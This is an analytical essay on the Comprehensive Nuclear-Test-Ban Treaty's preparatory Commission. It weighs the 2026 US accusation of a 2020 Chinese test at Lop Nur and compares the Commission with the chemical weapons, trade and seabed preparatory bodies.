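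A similar scare occurred in 2020, when press reports said that senior American officials had discussed a demonstration test. The reports alarmed a group of former officials and experts who advise the Commission, and Scoop published their protest as *Members Of CTBTO Group Of Eminent Persons Warn Against Any Demonstration Nuclear*. The test did not take place.

### The accusation against China, February 2026

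On 6 February 2026 DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament that China had carried out a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020 and had been preparing for tests with yields of hundreds of tons. He said that China had muffled the blast by decoupling, setting off the device in a large cavity. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, calls this the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory. In 2019 the State Department had said only that China had "probably" carried out weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018.

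The Commission issued a statement the same day. CTBTO (2026) quoted Floyd as saying that the network had detected no event "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion" at that time, and that later analysis had not changed this.

China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, said in an interview on 11 February that his words proved the accusation "completely groundless" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China's Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna*, 2026). Li accused the United States of inventing a pretext to resume its own tests and urged it to renew the five powers' commitment to a moratorium.

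On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, said that the event had occurred at 09:18 GMT with a magnitude of 2.75. He later told the Conference that the Makanchi station in Kazakhstan had recorded it, and that the signal fitted a single explosion rather than mining or an earthquake.

Once the Commission had an exact time to check, Floyd issued a second statement, which CTBTO (2026) published on 17 February. He said the network had detected two very small seismic events at that time, 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the network's 500-tonne threshold, so it was impossible to tell their cause with confidence from this data alone.

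The two statements are compatible, because an event too faint to classify does not have the recognisable characteristics of a test. But the first suggested more strongly than the data justified that no test had taken place. The second invalidates Li's conclusion, because a network that cannot identify the cause of an event cannot rule out a test. On 6 February, Floyd mentioned the 500-tonne limit before giving the reassuring finding, but he did not connect the two. His statement would have been harder to misuse if it had explained how little the network can determine about such small events.

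#### What the other evidence shows

The published positions of the two events are about 60 km apart, and both are well over 100 km from the Lop Nur test site, according to *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), a comment from the Japanese foreign policy institute JIIA. These positions are hard to reconcile with a single explosion at the site. However, positions based on faint signals from few stations are uncertain. Norway's NORSAR also detected a signal from the region but said it could not determine the exact location.

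NORSAR noticed that the signal had strong compressional waves, which push and pull the rock along their path, and weaker shear waves, which move it from side to side. Explosions typically produce that pattern because they push outwards in every direction. Small earthquakes can look similar when only one good station has recorded them, so NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the claim.

*Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found satellite images inconclusive. Imagery analysts had reported new drilling and building at the site by late 2023, but a country can use such a site for experiments that the Treaty allows.

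Decoupling makes an explosion's size hard to judge. The largest recorded reduction in apparent size, by a factor of 70, was in salt. In hard rock the factor is probably 20 to 40, according to the National Academy's 2012 report, which Liang cites. China's tests at Lop Nur were in granite and other rock, so a decoupled 400-ton explosion there would look like one of 10 to 20 tons. Even that might be detectable at a known test site, where seismologists have recordings of earlier explosions for comparison. A 2020 study by two experts at the Livermore weapons laboratory's research centre put the possible detection limit for such sites at a few tons.

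The usefulness of a secret test also depends on its size. According to the Academy, explosions below 100 tons help with safety tests and simple low-yield weapons, and those between 100 tons and a kiloton can help improve more advanced designs. A country would learn much less from an experiment that barely started a chain reaction.

Analysts disagree about how seriously to take the charge. In OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026), the Chinese nuclear specialist Tong Zhao takes it seriously because it is consistent with years of activity at Lop Nur and may rest on secret intelligence. Yeaw declined to say whether such intelligence exists. SWP (2026), a research institute funded by the German government, also considers the seismic evidence inconclusive but faults Beijing for offering no convincing explanation. The Polish institute PISM's *Alleged Violation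 of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026) notes that no other government has confirmed the claim. China has denied the charge without commenting on the two seismic events.

The public evidence does not establish whether China conducted a nuclear test, and nearly six years had passed before anyone could have begun to look for traces.

### From accusation to private talks, September to November 2026

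By September Washington and Beijing were discussing the matter privately. American officials had raised Lop Nur with the Chinese at meetings in Geneva, New York and Casablanca and had proposed using radiation and seismic sensors to check for tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Kommersant's *WSJ*. They planned another round of talks in October.

On 30 September the United States set off a large charge of conventional explosive in a cavity about 300 metres under the Nevada desert, to learn how to recognise a decoupled explosion. Türkiye's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar* reports that Washington had still not said clearly whether it would resume nuclear explosions. At the Commission's 67th session, Iran complained that Trump's calls for testing breached the duty of a signatory and criticised American subcritical experiments, which the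 Treaty does not prohibit.

In mid-November Russia's ambassador in Vienna, Mikhail Ulyanov, urged all nuclear powers to keep to their moratoria but said it would be "too optimistic" to rule out new tests. Comănescu (2026) reports in *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global. Rusia amenință cu un răspuns proporțional* that he repeated the promise of a proportionate response.

Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but gave no timetable. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported no plans for arms control talks and no pledge on testing.

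### How much of the restraint is due to the Commission?

The Commission cannot have caused the five nuclear-weapon states to stop testing. The last test by any of them was in July 1996, four months before the Commission existed, and the Commission still had no certified stations in March 1997. At most, it could have helped to keep them from testing again, and there are other explanations for why they have not.

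Computer simulation gives experienced nuclear powers a substitute for testing. It works best for the United States, which can check its models against more than 1,000 tests, and less well for China, which has 45. But it does not explain why India and Pakistan, which have far less data, have not tested since 1998. Townhall's *Here's Why Palmer Luckey Thinks the US Needs to Start Testing Nuclear* (2026) reports that Luckey, founder of the arms company Anduril, called for new tests at a conference on 18 November 2026 because models of how a nuclear blast affects electronics date from a time of much larger transistors. He has a commercial interest, since Anduril builds military electronics, but his point about old data is reasonable. However, it supports a different kind of test from those that weapon designers want, and the 1963 treaty would prohibit doing it in the air or in space.

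The disadvantage of testing first better explains American behaviour. Experts interviewed for Losey's Defense News article *Experts* (2025) agreed that other countries would follow the United States if it resumed testing, and would use the chance to catch up. The United States has the most test data, so it has the most to lose from a general return to testing. China, by contrast, might gain from new tests if another country took the blame for starting.

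Floyd also expects a "domino effect" if a major power tests. The record partly supports this. Pakistan tested 17 days after India in 1998, but no other State followed North Korea in the eleven years in which it tested. States seem to test in response to their rivals' tests but not to those of other States. The United States, Russia and China are rivals, so there is a real danger that a test by one would lead the others to test.

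Political consequences also discourage testing. India and Pakistan have much more trade to lose from sanctions than North Korea, which tested despite them, and any American president who ordered a test would face opposition in Congress and from the public.

The Commission could discourage testing through its monitoring network, which makes it hard to hide any sizable test. A government that wants secrecy must use a very small explosion or set it off in a dug cavity. If the American accusation is true, China took such steps, which suggests that it feared being caught. But the United States has its own detection network, and China may have feared that more.

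The Commission can also reassure governments that their rivals are not testing. This probably matters more, because both American and Russian officials justify their threats by pointing to what others do. The 2026 dispute showed that this reassurance is limited at very small yields, but also that shared data is useful. Makanchi, the station the Americans cited, belongs to the Commission's network, so China and every other signatory could examine the same recordings, which they could not have done if the claim had relied on secret sensors.

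Neither influence stops a State that wants to test openly. The demonstration test that American officials discussed in 2020 was meant to be noticed, so better detection could not have deterred it. The same goes for the tests Trump threatened in 2025.

Better evidence would have to come from decisions in which the explanations predict different things:

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence that would count |
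|---|---|---|
| Simulation is enough | Pressure to test grows when new designs or ageing warheads go beyond the old data | Weapons laboratories' private advice to their governments |
| Going first costs too much | Once one major power tests, its rivals soon follow | Response to a first test by the United States, Russia or China |
| Political cost or the norm | Officials drop a test plan because of allies, sanctions or the public | Records of the American discussions in 2020 |
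| Fear of detection by the Commission | Secret work stays small, and moves away from well-covered regions | Test-site activity before and after nearby stations opened |
| Reassurance by the Commission | Threats to test ease when monitoring improves | Effects of new sensors at Lop Nur, if China accepts them |

Most of these records are secret, and governments have tested too rarely for statistics to help. Until the records become available, the timing of the moratoria and the American fear of letting other countries catch up are better-supported explanations for why governments rarely test than anything the Commission has done. The Commission's contribution is probably real but smaller, and greatest for tests that a government would want to hide but that are large enough to detect. The proposed sensors at Lop Nur would provide the clearest new evidence. If Washington stopped threatening to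 test once it could check the site itself, monitoring would deserve more of the credit. If the threats continued, suspicion of China was probably not the main reason for them.

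## A preparatory body that finished its work: chemical weapons, 1993 to 1997

When governments founded the test-ban Commission in November 1996, they had a recent model in the preparatory body that the States that signed the Chemical Weapons Convention had set up in The Hague nearly four years earlier. The Convention, which bans making, storing and using chemical weapons, entered into force on 29 April 1997, and the preparatory body closed within weeks.

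### Founding and organization

The Convention opened for signature on 13 January 1993 at a conference in Paris, where the signatories also approved a resolution creating the Preparatory Commission for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The Commission first met in The Hague on 8 February, as Stock notes in *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, and had held five plenary sessions by the end of the year.

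The OPCW Preparatory Commission eventually had 162 member States and took every decision by consensus, according to its *Final Report of the Preparatory Commission* (1997). One working group dealt with administration and money and another with verification, an arrangement the test-ban Commission later copied. The verification group alone set up twenty groups of experts.

A Provisional Technical Secretariat did the daily work under Ian Kenyon, a British diplomat. He had a degree in chemical engineering and had served in Britain's delegation to the Conference on Disarmament, according to OPCW's *Obituary* (2008). Members agreed at their first session that if the Secretariat's head came from a developed country, the first head of the permanent organization should come from a developing one.

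### Forms, instruments and laboratories

Under the Convention, States declare their chemical weapons, the factories that made them and certain civilian chemical plants, and inspectors check the declarations on site. The chemical Commission therefore had to write many rules, buy equipment and train people, but it did not have to build a worldwide network.

Members had to settle many small details of the declaration forms. They agreed, for example, that States should round their total stock of each chemical up to the nearest tonne and name every place where they stored weapons. States also had to say which of 107 recognized reference systems they had used for a site's coordinates, because the same coordinates can refer to places hundreds of metres apart in different systems.

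The experts worked out how long an inspection team should normally stay at a weapons store (48 to 168 hours) and how the host could check the team's instruments on arrival. Some of these instruments use ultrasound or neutrons to examine a shell without opening it. A chemical company might worry that an infrared analyser would reveal its commercial secrets, so the experts suggested software that would report only whether a banned chemical was present.

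The Secretariat bought about 15,000 items of equipment and checked each type against agreed specifications. Several member States tested the most important items.

A sample from an inspection could become evidence that a State had broken the Convention, so other States would need to trust the laboratories that analysed it. The Secretariat tested laboratories around the world by sending them control samples and comparing their results. To qualify for real samples, a laboratory had to do well in these tests regularly and have outside accreditation. Finland donated the computer system for a database of reference measurements, which analysts would use to identify banned chemicals.

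### A two-year plan that took more than four years

The Convention would enter into force 180 days after any 65 States had ratified it, but no earlier than two years after it opened for signature. The test-ban treaty has the same 180-day and two-year periods, but requires ratification by 44 named States.

In 1993 the chemical weapons Commission planned for the treaty to enter into force in January 1995, the earliest possible date. It divided its work into two phases. In the first, a fairly small staff would do drafting and routine work. In the second, the Commission would hire more people and prepare to start inspections. The second phase would begin on 16 July 1994 or on the day of the 65th ratification, whichever came later. It began with the 65th ratification on 31 October 1996, more than two years later than planned.

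The plan limited the cost of the delay, as its budgets show. The amounts are in millions of Dutch guilders, each worth a little under 60 US cents on average in those years:

| Budget | Amount | Members still owing in April 1997 | Share unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 15.7 | 51 | about 2% |
| 1994 | 34.4 | 68 | 3% |
| 1995 | 27.3 | 77 | 3% |
| 1996, first phase | 24.9 | 85 | 4% |
| 1996, second phase | 30.4 | 97 | 37% |
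| 1997, to one month after entry into force | 13.2 | 116 | 32% |

The shares assume that members were billed for the whole budget. Planned spending peaked in 1994, when members still hoped the Convention would soon enter into force, then fell by more than a quarter over two years. The first-phase budgets from 1995 onwards totalled 65.4 million guilders, compared with 50.1 million for the first two years. The later total is a rough measure of what the wait cost, although much of the work done in that time was useful.

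The six budgets totaled about $83 million. Adjusted for inflation, that is only about a quarter more than the test-ban Commission's budget for 2025.

Most members eventually paid the early bills, but the money for the second phase arrived much more slowly. The Secretariat needed it within six months. Governments had known for years that this bill might come, but not when, so it was hard to include in a national budget. Two weeks before the Convention entered into force, more than a third of the money had still not arrived.

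The Paris resolution contained no penalty for late payment. Kenyon and Sims (2000) explain in *Draft Resolution Establishing the Preparatory Commission* that having no legal basis for acting against non-payers did little harm in a body that lasted four years. The test-ban resolution added a rule that a State a year behind on its payments loses its vote.

The delay affected staffing in a similar way. Until the 65th ratification the Secretariat had 123 authorized posts, and afterwards it could have 229. By 11 April 1997 it had filled 175 of them. Another 148 people had started training as inspectors in January.

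If the Secretariat had hired its inspectors in 1994, it would have had to pay them for more than two years with nothing to inspect, or lose them to other jobs. Waiting avoided this, but 180 days was too short to recruit and train everyone, and the trainees were still on their courses two weeks before entry into force. The office staff worked on fixed-term contracts for an organization whose starting date kept changing.

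The test-ban Commission could not have used the same plan. If its Secretariat had waited for the last ratification before building the network, it would have had nothing ready.

### The 65th ratification and the US Senate

Hungary deposited the 65th ratification on 31 October 1996, which fixed the date of entry into force at 29 April 1997. The United States had signed in January 1993 but still had not ratified. A Senate vote planned for September 1996 had fallen through when Bob Dole, the Republican presidential candidate, opposed the Convention and its supporters realized they might lose.

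Until October 1996, a senator who wanted to delay could argue that nothing would happen without the United States. After that, the Convention was going to take effect whatever the Senate did. If the United States missed the date, it would have no vote at the first conference and no seat on the first Executive Council, and the new organization could not employ American inspectors because its staff had to be citizens of States Parties. The Convention also restricts trade in certain chemicals with States outside it, so American chemical companies had a commercial reason to press for ratification.

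Jesse Helms, who later held up the test-ban treaty in his committee, also opposed the chemical weapons treaty. But the Republican leader, Trent Lott, brought it to the full Senate. The Senate approved it on 24 April by 74 votes to 26, with 67 needed, and attached 28 conditions. Twenty-nine Republicans voted for it, compared with four who voted for the test ban in 1999. The United States ratified it the next day, four days before the deadline.

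The deadline explains the timing of the Senate's vote better than its result. Republican presidents had negotiated and signed the Convention, and an earlier American law already required the army to destroy most of its chemical weapons. Dole changed his mind the day before the vote, and Clinton made concessions to win over doubtful senators. But none of this required a decision in April 1997, and without a deadline the opponents could have kept delaying, as they did with the test ban.

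Other governments also hurried to ratify. The number of ratifications rose from 65 to 87 during the 180 days, and China ratified on the same day as the United States. Pakistan, Iran and Russia followed by early November 1997. India had already ratified in September 1996.

### What the chemical Commission left unresolved

The chemical Commission held its last session from 9 to 15 April 1997. Its final report contains 63 numbered entries on unresolved issues. They include:

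- the new organization's budget and staff rules, which it needed at once;
- how to divide up some of the seats on the first Executive Council;
- what exactly counts as a chemical weapon, particularly when it comes to munitions and equipment;
- how to judge whether shells made between 1925 and 1946 are still usable;
- at what concentration a mixture containing a listed chemical becomes subject to the rules;
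- whether to cover plants that process castor beans, which contain the poison ricin;
- who pays for verifying the destruction of weapons;
- the timing of notice before a challenge inspection, which one State can demand at a site in another.

Some of these questions were technical, but most had consequences for particular governments. Whether old shells counted as usable, for instance, affected how strictly a State had to treat munitions left over from the Second World War. A low threshold for mixtures would have brought more chemical plants under inspection. Because the chemical Commission worked by consensus, a State could block any answer it disliked, and before October 1996 members had no deadline for agreeing.

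The new organization could start before governments had settled most of the open questions. It needed a budget and staff rules first, but governments were still negotiating the limits for one group of chemicals in mixtures until 2009.

The Paris resolution had asked the chemical Commission to settle how officials would take decisions inside the permanent organization, but members never agreed. Kenyon and Sims concluded from this that the organization's head should decide such matters, and left them out of their model resolution for a biological weapons organization. Governments never created that organization, because the negotiations collapsed in 2001.

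### The handover

The chemical weapons Commission prepared a formal agreement to transfer its assets, debts, records, contracts and functions to the OPCW. A liquidator would close its accounts. Staff did not transfer automatically. The head of the OPCW would decide whom to recruit, and those recruited kept the benefits they had already earned.

Members approved some of the last documents by silence, which helped them meet the deadline. For example, they settled the text of the headquarters agreement with the Netherlands, and it became final because no delegation objected by 10 January 1997. The Dutch government was then to apply it provisionally until the new organization could approve it.

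The OPCW's first conference opened on 6 May, a week after entry into force, and appointed José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, as head, in keeping with the bargain of 1993. It made its decision on the transfer on 14 May, according to the OPCW's *Preparatory Commission*, a list of the commission's documents. The OPCW took over a working laboratory, the equipment store, the draft rules and a half-finished headquarters. Construction of the headquarters had begun in May 1996, before the Convention had enough ratifications to enter into force.

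### The test ban under the 65-State rule

The Convention's rule can be applied to the test-ban treaty by listing the treaty's ratifications by date. The list needs to include Russia's ratification of 30 June 2000, which current tables omit because Russia has since withdrawn it. *Status of CTBT Signatures and Ratification* (2012), a US State Department list from the Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance, predates the withdrawal.

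With Russia included, the numbers are:

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Test-ban treaty under the same rule |
|---|---|---|
| Opened for signature | 13 January 1993 | 24 September 1996 |
| 65th ratification | 31 October 1996 (Hungary) | 20 September 2000 (Gabon) |
| Days from opening to the 65th | 1,387 | 1,457 |
| Entry into force | 29 April 1997 | 19 March 2001 |
| Ratifications by that date | 87 | 75 |

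The test-ban treaty took only ten weeks longer than the Convention to reach 65 ratifications, so support for the two grew at about the same rate. The Convention is in force and the treaty is not because the treaty must be ratified by 44 listed States. Under the Convention's rule of 65 ratifications, the treaty's first conference would have met by 18 April 2001, and the test-ban Commission would have closed after about four and a half years, much as the chemical weapons commission did.

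The calculation assumes that governments would have ratified on the same dates under a different rule, though some probably would not have. Russia, Britain and France could ratify knowing that the ban would not bind them until their rivals had joined. Without Russia, Laos would have been the 65th state to ratify, on 5 October 2000, and the treaty would have entered into force on 3 April 2001. If Britain and France had also held back, Kenya would have been the 65th, and the treaty would have entered into force on 29 May 2001.

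A deadline might have led other States to ratify sooner. The Convention gained 22 more ratifications in the 180 days after its 65th, while the test-ban treaty, which had no deadline, gained ten in the 180 days after its own 65th.

The verification system would not have been ready, because the network was only about 60% operational more than five years after the calculated date.

### A test ban without the United States, China and India

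In March 2001 the treaty would have bound three nuclear powers, Russia, Britain and France, but not the United States, China, India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea. Most of the other parties, such as Japan, Germany and Brazil, had already promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, so a legal ban on testing would have added little to their obligations.

A deadline for the test ban would also have put less pressure on the Senate than the chemical weapons deadline did in 1997. When the Senate rejected the test ban in October 1999, 51 States had ratified it, and under the 65-State rule senators could have expected it to enter into force within about two years. But the treaty has no trade restrictions against States outside it, and no large American industry stood to lose if the United States stayed out. The ban would have taken effect two months into the presidency of George W. Bush, who opposed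 ratification.

The treaty would still have let States Parties request an inspection in Russia, which the United States accuses of carrying out very small nuclear tests. As a non-party, the United States could not have made the request, but a party that shared its suspicions, such as Britain, could have. Russia would also have found it harder to leave. In 2023 it withdrew its ratification, which had not yet bound it to the ban. Had the treaty been in force, Russia would have had to give six months' notice and explain which extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk.

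On the other hand, Russia would have been bound while the United States and China were free to test. The 44-State rule was meant to prevent that situation, and Russia might well have left before 2023 if either country had started preparing for tests. India and Pakistan had already tested in 1998, and North Korea would probably have ignored the ban, as it ignored the Security Council.

Only States Parties can belong to the permanent organization, so once the Commission had closed, neither the United States nor China would have owed dues or had an automatic right to the verification system's data. Together they pay about 42% of the budget on the current scale, so the remaining members would have had to pay about 1.7 times as much to replace the money. The organization would also have needed new arrangements for the stations on American and Chinese territory, including those nearest to Nevada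 and Lop Nur.

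## Do early technical bodies bring a treaty closer or take its place?

The preparatory body for the chemical weapons ban closed after a little over four years, while the test-ban Commission reached its thirtieth anniversary in November 2026 with its preparatory work still under way. Supporters think this work will eventually help bring the Treaty into force, but sceptics suspect that many governments already have most of what they wanted from the Treaty.

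### The case for starting early

A government that doubts a ban can be verified has a legitimate reason not to join it. A working monitoring network weakens that reason, because doubters then have to say which explosions they think it would miss. *Verification in multilateral nuclear disarmament* records a warning from some experts at Wilton Park that if diplomats write a treaty first, they will fix its political limits before they know what instruments can do.

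Early work also trains people who can advise their governments. CTBTO reports that more than 12,700 technical staff have been trained since 1999, and about 2,000 people in 153 States have access to its data. In many governments these specialists are probably the only officials who deal with the test ban regularly. Whenever North Korea tested, they could brief ministers using data their own government had received, which kept attention on the Treaty.

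The ban would be enforceable from its first day, because nobody would have to build the monitoring network in the 180 days between the last required ratification and the treaty's entry into force.

### The case that the interim body becomes the substitute

A State that signs the Treaty but never ratifies it gets the monitoring data, a vote on the budget, training and staff posts while avoiding the full legal commitment. Ratifying would bring it almost nothing more at present, apart from a say in decisions at the Article XIV conferences, because the ban cannot take effect until the other required States ratify. Carlson reports the complaint that the United States cannot keep taking the data indefinitely while refusing to ratify the Treaty. The Commission even helps some States that have not ratified take part in its work. In 2025 it supported an Iranian expert's participation in its technical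 working group, according to CTBTO's annual report.

The Treaty's supporters can also get used to the arrangement. Members had budgeted about $3.1 billion for the Commission by 2025. Officials who must defend that spending every year have good reason to stress what the network already does, but the better it seems to work, the less urgent entry into force looks. In 2016 the Security Council recognised that the monitoring system contributed to regional stability "even absent entry into force". The Council meant this as praise, but it could also reassure a government in no hurry to ratify.

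### Who ratified, and when

CTBTO's *Report of the Conference* (2025) lists the ratification dates of the Annex 2 States, including Russia's, which it has since cancelled. They run in almost the opposite direction to the growth of the network:

| Period | Annex 2 ratifications | State of the network |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 to early October 1999 | 26 | Construction had barely begun |
| Late October 1999 to 2001 | 5 | Early construction |
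| 2002 to 2012 | 5 | About 60% operational in 2006 |
| 2013 to November 2026 | 0, and Russia withdrew | More than 85% running in early 2013, 91% of stations certified by 2025 |

Most of the 36 therefore ratified before the verification system was finished. This does not mean that the network discouraged the others, because governments with few objections tend to ratify first, leaving the difficult cases until last. Many early ratifiers also gave up very little, having already renounced nuclear weapons. The trial network that the Group of Scientific Experts had built may have reassured them too.

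Only two Annex 2 States have ratified since the network detected its first nuclear test in October 2006. One was Colombia, in January 2008. By most accounts, a constitutional problem had delayed it, because the government could not easily pay dues to the Commission before ratification was complete. If so, the Commission's existence slowed Colombia's ratification.

Indonesia ratified in February 2012. Its government had said it would ratify after the United States, but in 2010 its foreign minister announced that it would go first to encourage others. None of the other holdouts followed. Neither case suggests that better detection changed a government's mind.

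Twelve signatories outside Annex 2 have ratified since March 2019, leaving only Nepal, Somalia and Yemen still to do so. Being able to get data without ratifying clearly does not stop most governments from ratifying. This is weak evidence about the Annex 2 holdouts, however, because few of the States that did ratify had any prospect of testing.

### Has better detection moved a holdout?

The number of stations used to locate North Korea's nuclear tests rose from 22 for the first, in 2006, to 189 for the sixth, in 2017. Analysts could place the 2017 explosion within an area of 109 square kilometres. CTBTO attributes the increase in stations partly to the greater strength of that explosion, but the network had also improved. No Annex 2 State has ratified the treaty since Indonesia, and four of the six tests came after Indonesia's ratification.

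Most of the nine States whose ratification is still needed have held back mainly over concerns that better seismometers would not resolve. India has objected that the Treaty lets the established nuclear powers keep their arsenals, and Pakistan considers India's position when deciding its own. Egypt points to Israel's absence from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Many observers expect China to wait for the United States.

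The United States and Israel are the most likely exceptions. The US Senate's objection about verification was much weaker by 2012, but the Treaty's supporters never had the votes to try again. Israel has linked ratification partly to the readiness of the verification system, including inspections, and partly to its treatment within its regional group. Koplow (2017) notes in *Sherlock Holmes Meets Rube Goldberg* that in 2016 Lassina Zerbo, then the Commission's head, described Israeli ratification as a question of when, not if. Ten years later Israel has not ratified. If it still has not done so after the inspection exercise in Namibia, its other reasons probably matter more than verification.

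Events in Washington in 2007 give the sceptics' argument some support. American officials who wanted the Commission's data had to defend only the dues, not ratification, because the country's signature already gave it access. But cutting off the data would probably not have led to ratification, since the officials could hardly have won over enough senators. India and Pakistan get no data because they have not signed, and this has not persuaded them to join.

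### Fourteen conferences on entry into force

Ratifying States hold Article XIV conferences to look for ways to speed up ratification, and the first of these may have had the clearest effect. Five Annex 2 States (South Korea, Bulgaria, Switzerland, Mexico and Romania) ratified in the twelve days before it opened in Vienna on 6 October 1999. Only ratifying States may take decisions at these conferences, so a government that wanted to participate fully had a reason to ratify in time. The US Senate rejected the Treaty a week after the conference opened, and no later conference followed a similar rush of ratifications.

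The 2003 conference adopted a declaration after a last-minute dispute between South Africa, Israel and Egypt over how to refer to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Johnson writes in *Beyond Article XIV* (2003) that the United States boycotted the meeting. An American delegation returned in 2009, but the attendance list for September 2025 includes neither the United States nor Russia. The Russian *Foreign Ministry statement on the reasons for Russia's refusal to participate* (2025) emphasised that Russia had attended every earlier conference.

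The 2025 conference lasted one day and drew 80 States, slightly fewer than in 2023. In its declaration, the conference regretted "the absence for many years of any further progress" among the Annex 2 States whose ratification the treaty still needs. The declaration set out fifteen measures, such as naming coordinators, holding regional seminars and offering legal help with ratification. The measure aimed most directly at the holdouts encourages them to report voluntarily on their practical steps towards joining. None has a deadline or a penalty.

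According to a footnote, Egypt and Israel joined this declaration, even though it urged nine States, including them, to ratify "without further delay". CTBTO (2025) reported that Egypt, Israel and China also spoke in support of the Treaty's object and purpose. A holdout can therefore support the Treaty every two years while giving up almost nothing. In *The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Languishes Amidst Geopolitical Standoffs*, Bjertén (2025) found that delegates repeatedly blamed the "complex" security situation.

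The conferences and the Commission's visits have worked better with small States. Tonga, for example, completed its ratification fourteen months after Floyd led a mission there in May 2025. The Commission also offers model legislation, which helps a government with few lawyers but cannot settle a dispute over nuclear weapons.

### Proposals to start without the missing States

The negotiators could have chosen an easier rule. They considered lists of between 29 and 93 States, and the United States suggested requiring only 95% of a list to ratify. At another point it proposed that, once all five recognised nuclear powers had ratified, a majority of the ratifying States could call a conference to waive the ratifications still missing from the list. Carlson reports that Britain opposed any waiver. Koplow, a law professor at Georgetown University, names China, Russia, Britain, Pakistan and Egypt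 among the States that insisted on the strict rule. Of those five, only Britain is now a ratifying State.

Koplow proposes that willing States conclude a short second treaty that adopts most of the CTBT's text and lets each of them waive the 44-State condition for itself. The ban would bind those States at once, and others could join later. He admits that the method is cumbersome and that ratification by all 44 would be better. Some parliaments might also have to approve the test ban a second time.

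Carlson considers a simpler waiver. On this view, the ratifying States have a right not to be bound until all 44 have joined, and they can agree to give it up, perhaps at an Article XIV conference. If they then set up the Treaty's institutions and acted as though it were in force, he argues, the legal position would come to match their practice. But a ratifying State that disagreed could not be forced to go along, and the negotiators had deliberately left out a waiver. Russia's withdrawal means that the consent of one likely objector is no longer needed.

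A third option is for a group of volunteer states to apply only the ban itself provisionally. In 2019 Carlson thought governments could launch this within months, and that it would matter most if France, Russia and Britain took part. Without Russia, it would add two nuclear powers that have ratified the Treaty and already observe testing moratoria. If few states joined, support for the Treaty would also look weaker than it is.

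Carlson concluded that bringing the whole Treaty into force early was unrealistic without consensus among the ratifying States, because a split could leave two competing systems. Supporters disagree about whether the ban should start without the United States. Early entry into force might put more pressure on the holdouts, or it might relieve them of blame for blocking the Treaty.

Even if the plan worked, interim arrangements would have to continue for stations in States that had signed but not ratified. The ratifying States have not taken up any of these ideas, which is some evidence that they find the present arrangement acceptable. They may judge that the American and Chinese contributions are worth more than a ban that included neither country.

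### The trade organization that never opened

The clearest case of an early body taking its treaty's place comes from trade. At a conference in Havana in March 1948, 53 governments signed the final act containing a charter for an International Trade Organization. They also created the Interim Commission, with a small staff under a British official, Eric Wyndham White, to prepare for the organization's opening.

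Twenty-three governments had already negotiated another agreement, the GATT, in 1947. It was a package of tariff cuts and trade rules, and some of the governments had begun applying it provisionally in January 1948. The governments expected the new organization to take over the GATT. The US president could join it under powers Congress had already given him to negotiate tariffs, but the charter needed congressional approval.

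Congress never approved the charter of the International Trade Organization (ITO), and in December 1950 the Truman administration announced that it would stop asking. Most other governments had been waiting for the United States. The staff of the ITO's Interim Commission went on running the GATT, and on paper they still worked for the commission until the World Trade Organization replaced the GATT in 1995.

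The Interim Commission made it easier to do without the charter, because its trained staff was available to the GATT, but it did not defeat the charter. The GATT also gave governments the tariff cuts they wanted most. They lost the charter's rules on cartels, employment and commodity agreements, which had fewer powerful supporters. Governments have similarly kept the test ban's monitoring and left the binding ban and inspections for later. But no second agreement has replaced the CTBT, so its supporters are still trying to bring it into force.

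### Mining claims before the seabed treaty

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea placed deep seabed minerals under a future International Seabed Authority. The United States, Britain and West Germany refused to sign, mainly because its mining rules limited production and could require companies to share technology. The signatories created a preparatory commission, which met from March 1983 to August 1994, but the United States refused to take part.

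This commission could register a State or company that had already spent at least $30 million on exploration as a "pioneer investor", with the exclusive right to explore an area, though not yet to mine it. In return, the investor had to identify a second area of equal estimated value for the future Authority. The commission registered seven claims between 1987 and 1994, for India, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, China, South Korea and a group made up mainly of eastern European States.

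A government had to sign the Convention to obtain a claim and would eventually have to become a party to keep it. The six countries with claims of their own all ratified within three years of the Convention's entry into force, with Russia taking the place of the Soviet Union, but none did so while the preparatory commission existed. The early benefits had not hurried them, but they may have wanted to protect their claims once the Convention became binding.

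The Convention's ratifications also explain the timing. It needed only 60, and Guyana deposited the sixtieth in November 1993, so the Convention would enter into force a year later. Nearly all the ratifying States were developing countries, so the Authority would have opened without most of the countries able to pay for it or mine the seabed.

Meanwhile, governments had been renegotiating the mining rules outside the preparatory commission, in talks the UN Secretary-General started in 1990. In July 1994 they adopted an agreement that dropped or softened the disputed provisions. Koplow models his test-ban proposal on that agreement because it changed a treaty that dozens of States had ratified but that was not yet in force.

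Germany joined in October 1994 and Britain in 1997. The United States signed the 1994 agreement and became a provisional member of the Authority. It lost that membership in November 1998 because it had still not ratified, and the loss did not persuade the Senate to act.

### What separates the four cases

| Body | Could one State legally block the treaty? | Benefits before or without ratification | Main resistance | Result |
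|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade, from 1948 | No, 20 acceptances would have been enough after the first year | Tariff cuts through the GATT | US Congress | The GATT took the charter's place |
| Seabed, 1983 to 1994 | No, 60 ratifications were enough | Exploration claims for signatories, which had to join later to keep them | United States, Britain, West Germany | In force after renegotiation |
| Chemical weapons, 1993 to 1997 | No, 65 ratifications were enough | Membership of the preparatory body only | Opponents in the US Senate | In force, with the United States |
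| Test ban, since 1996 | Yes, any of 44 | Data, training and a vote for all signatories | Nine Annex 2 States | Not in force |

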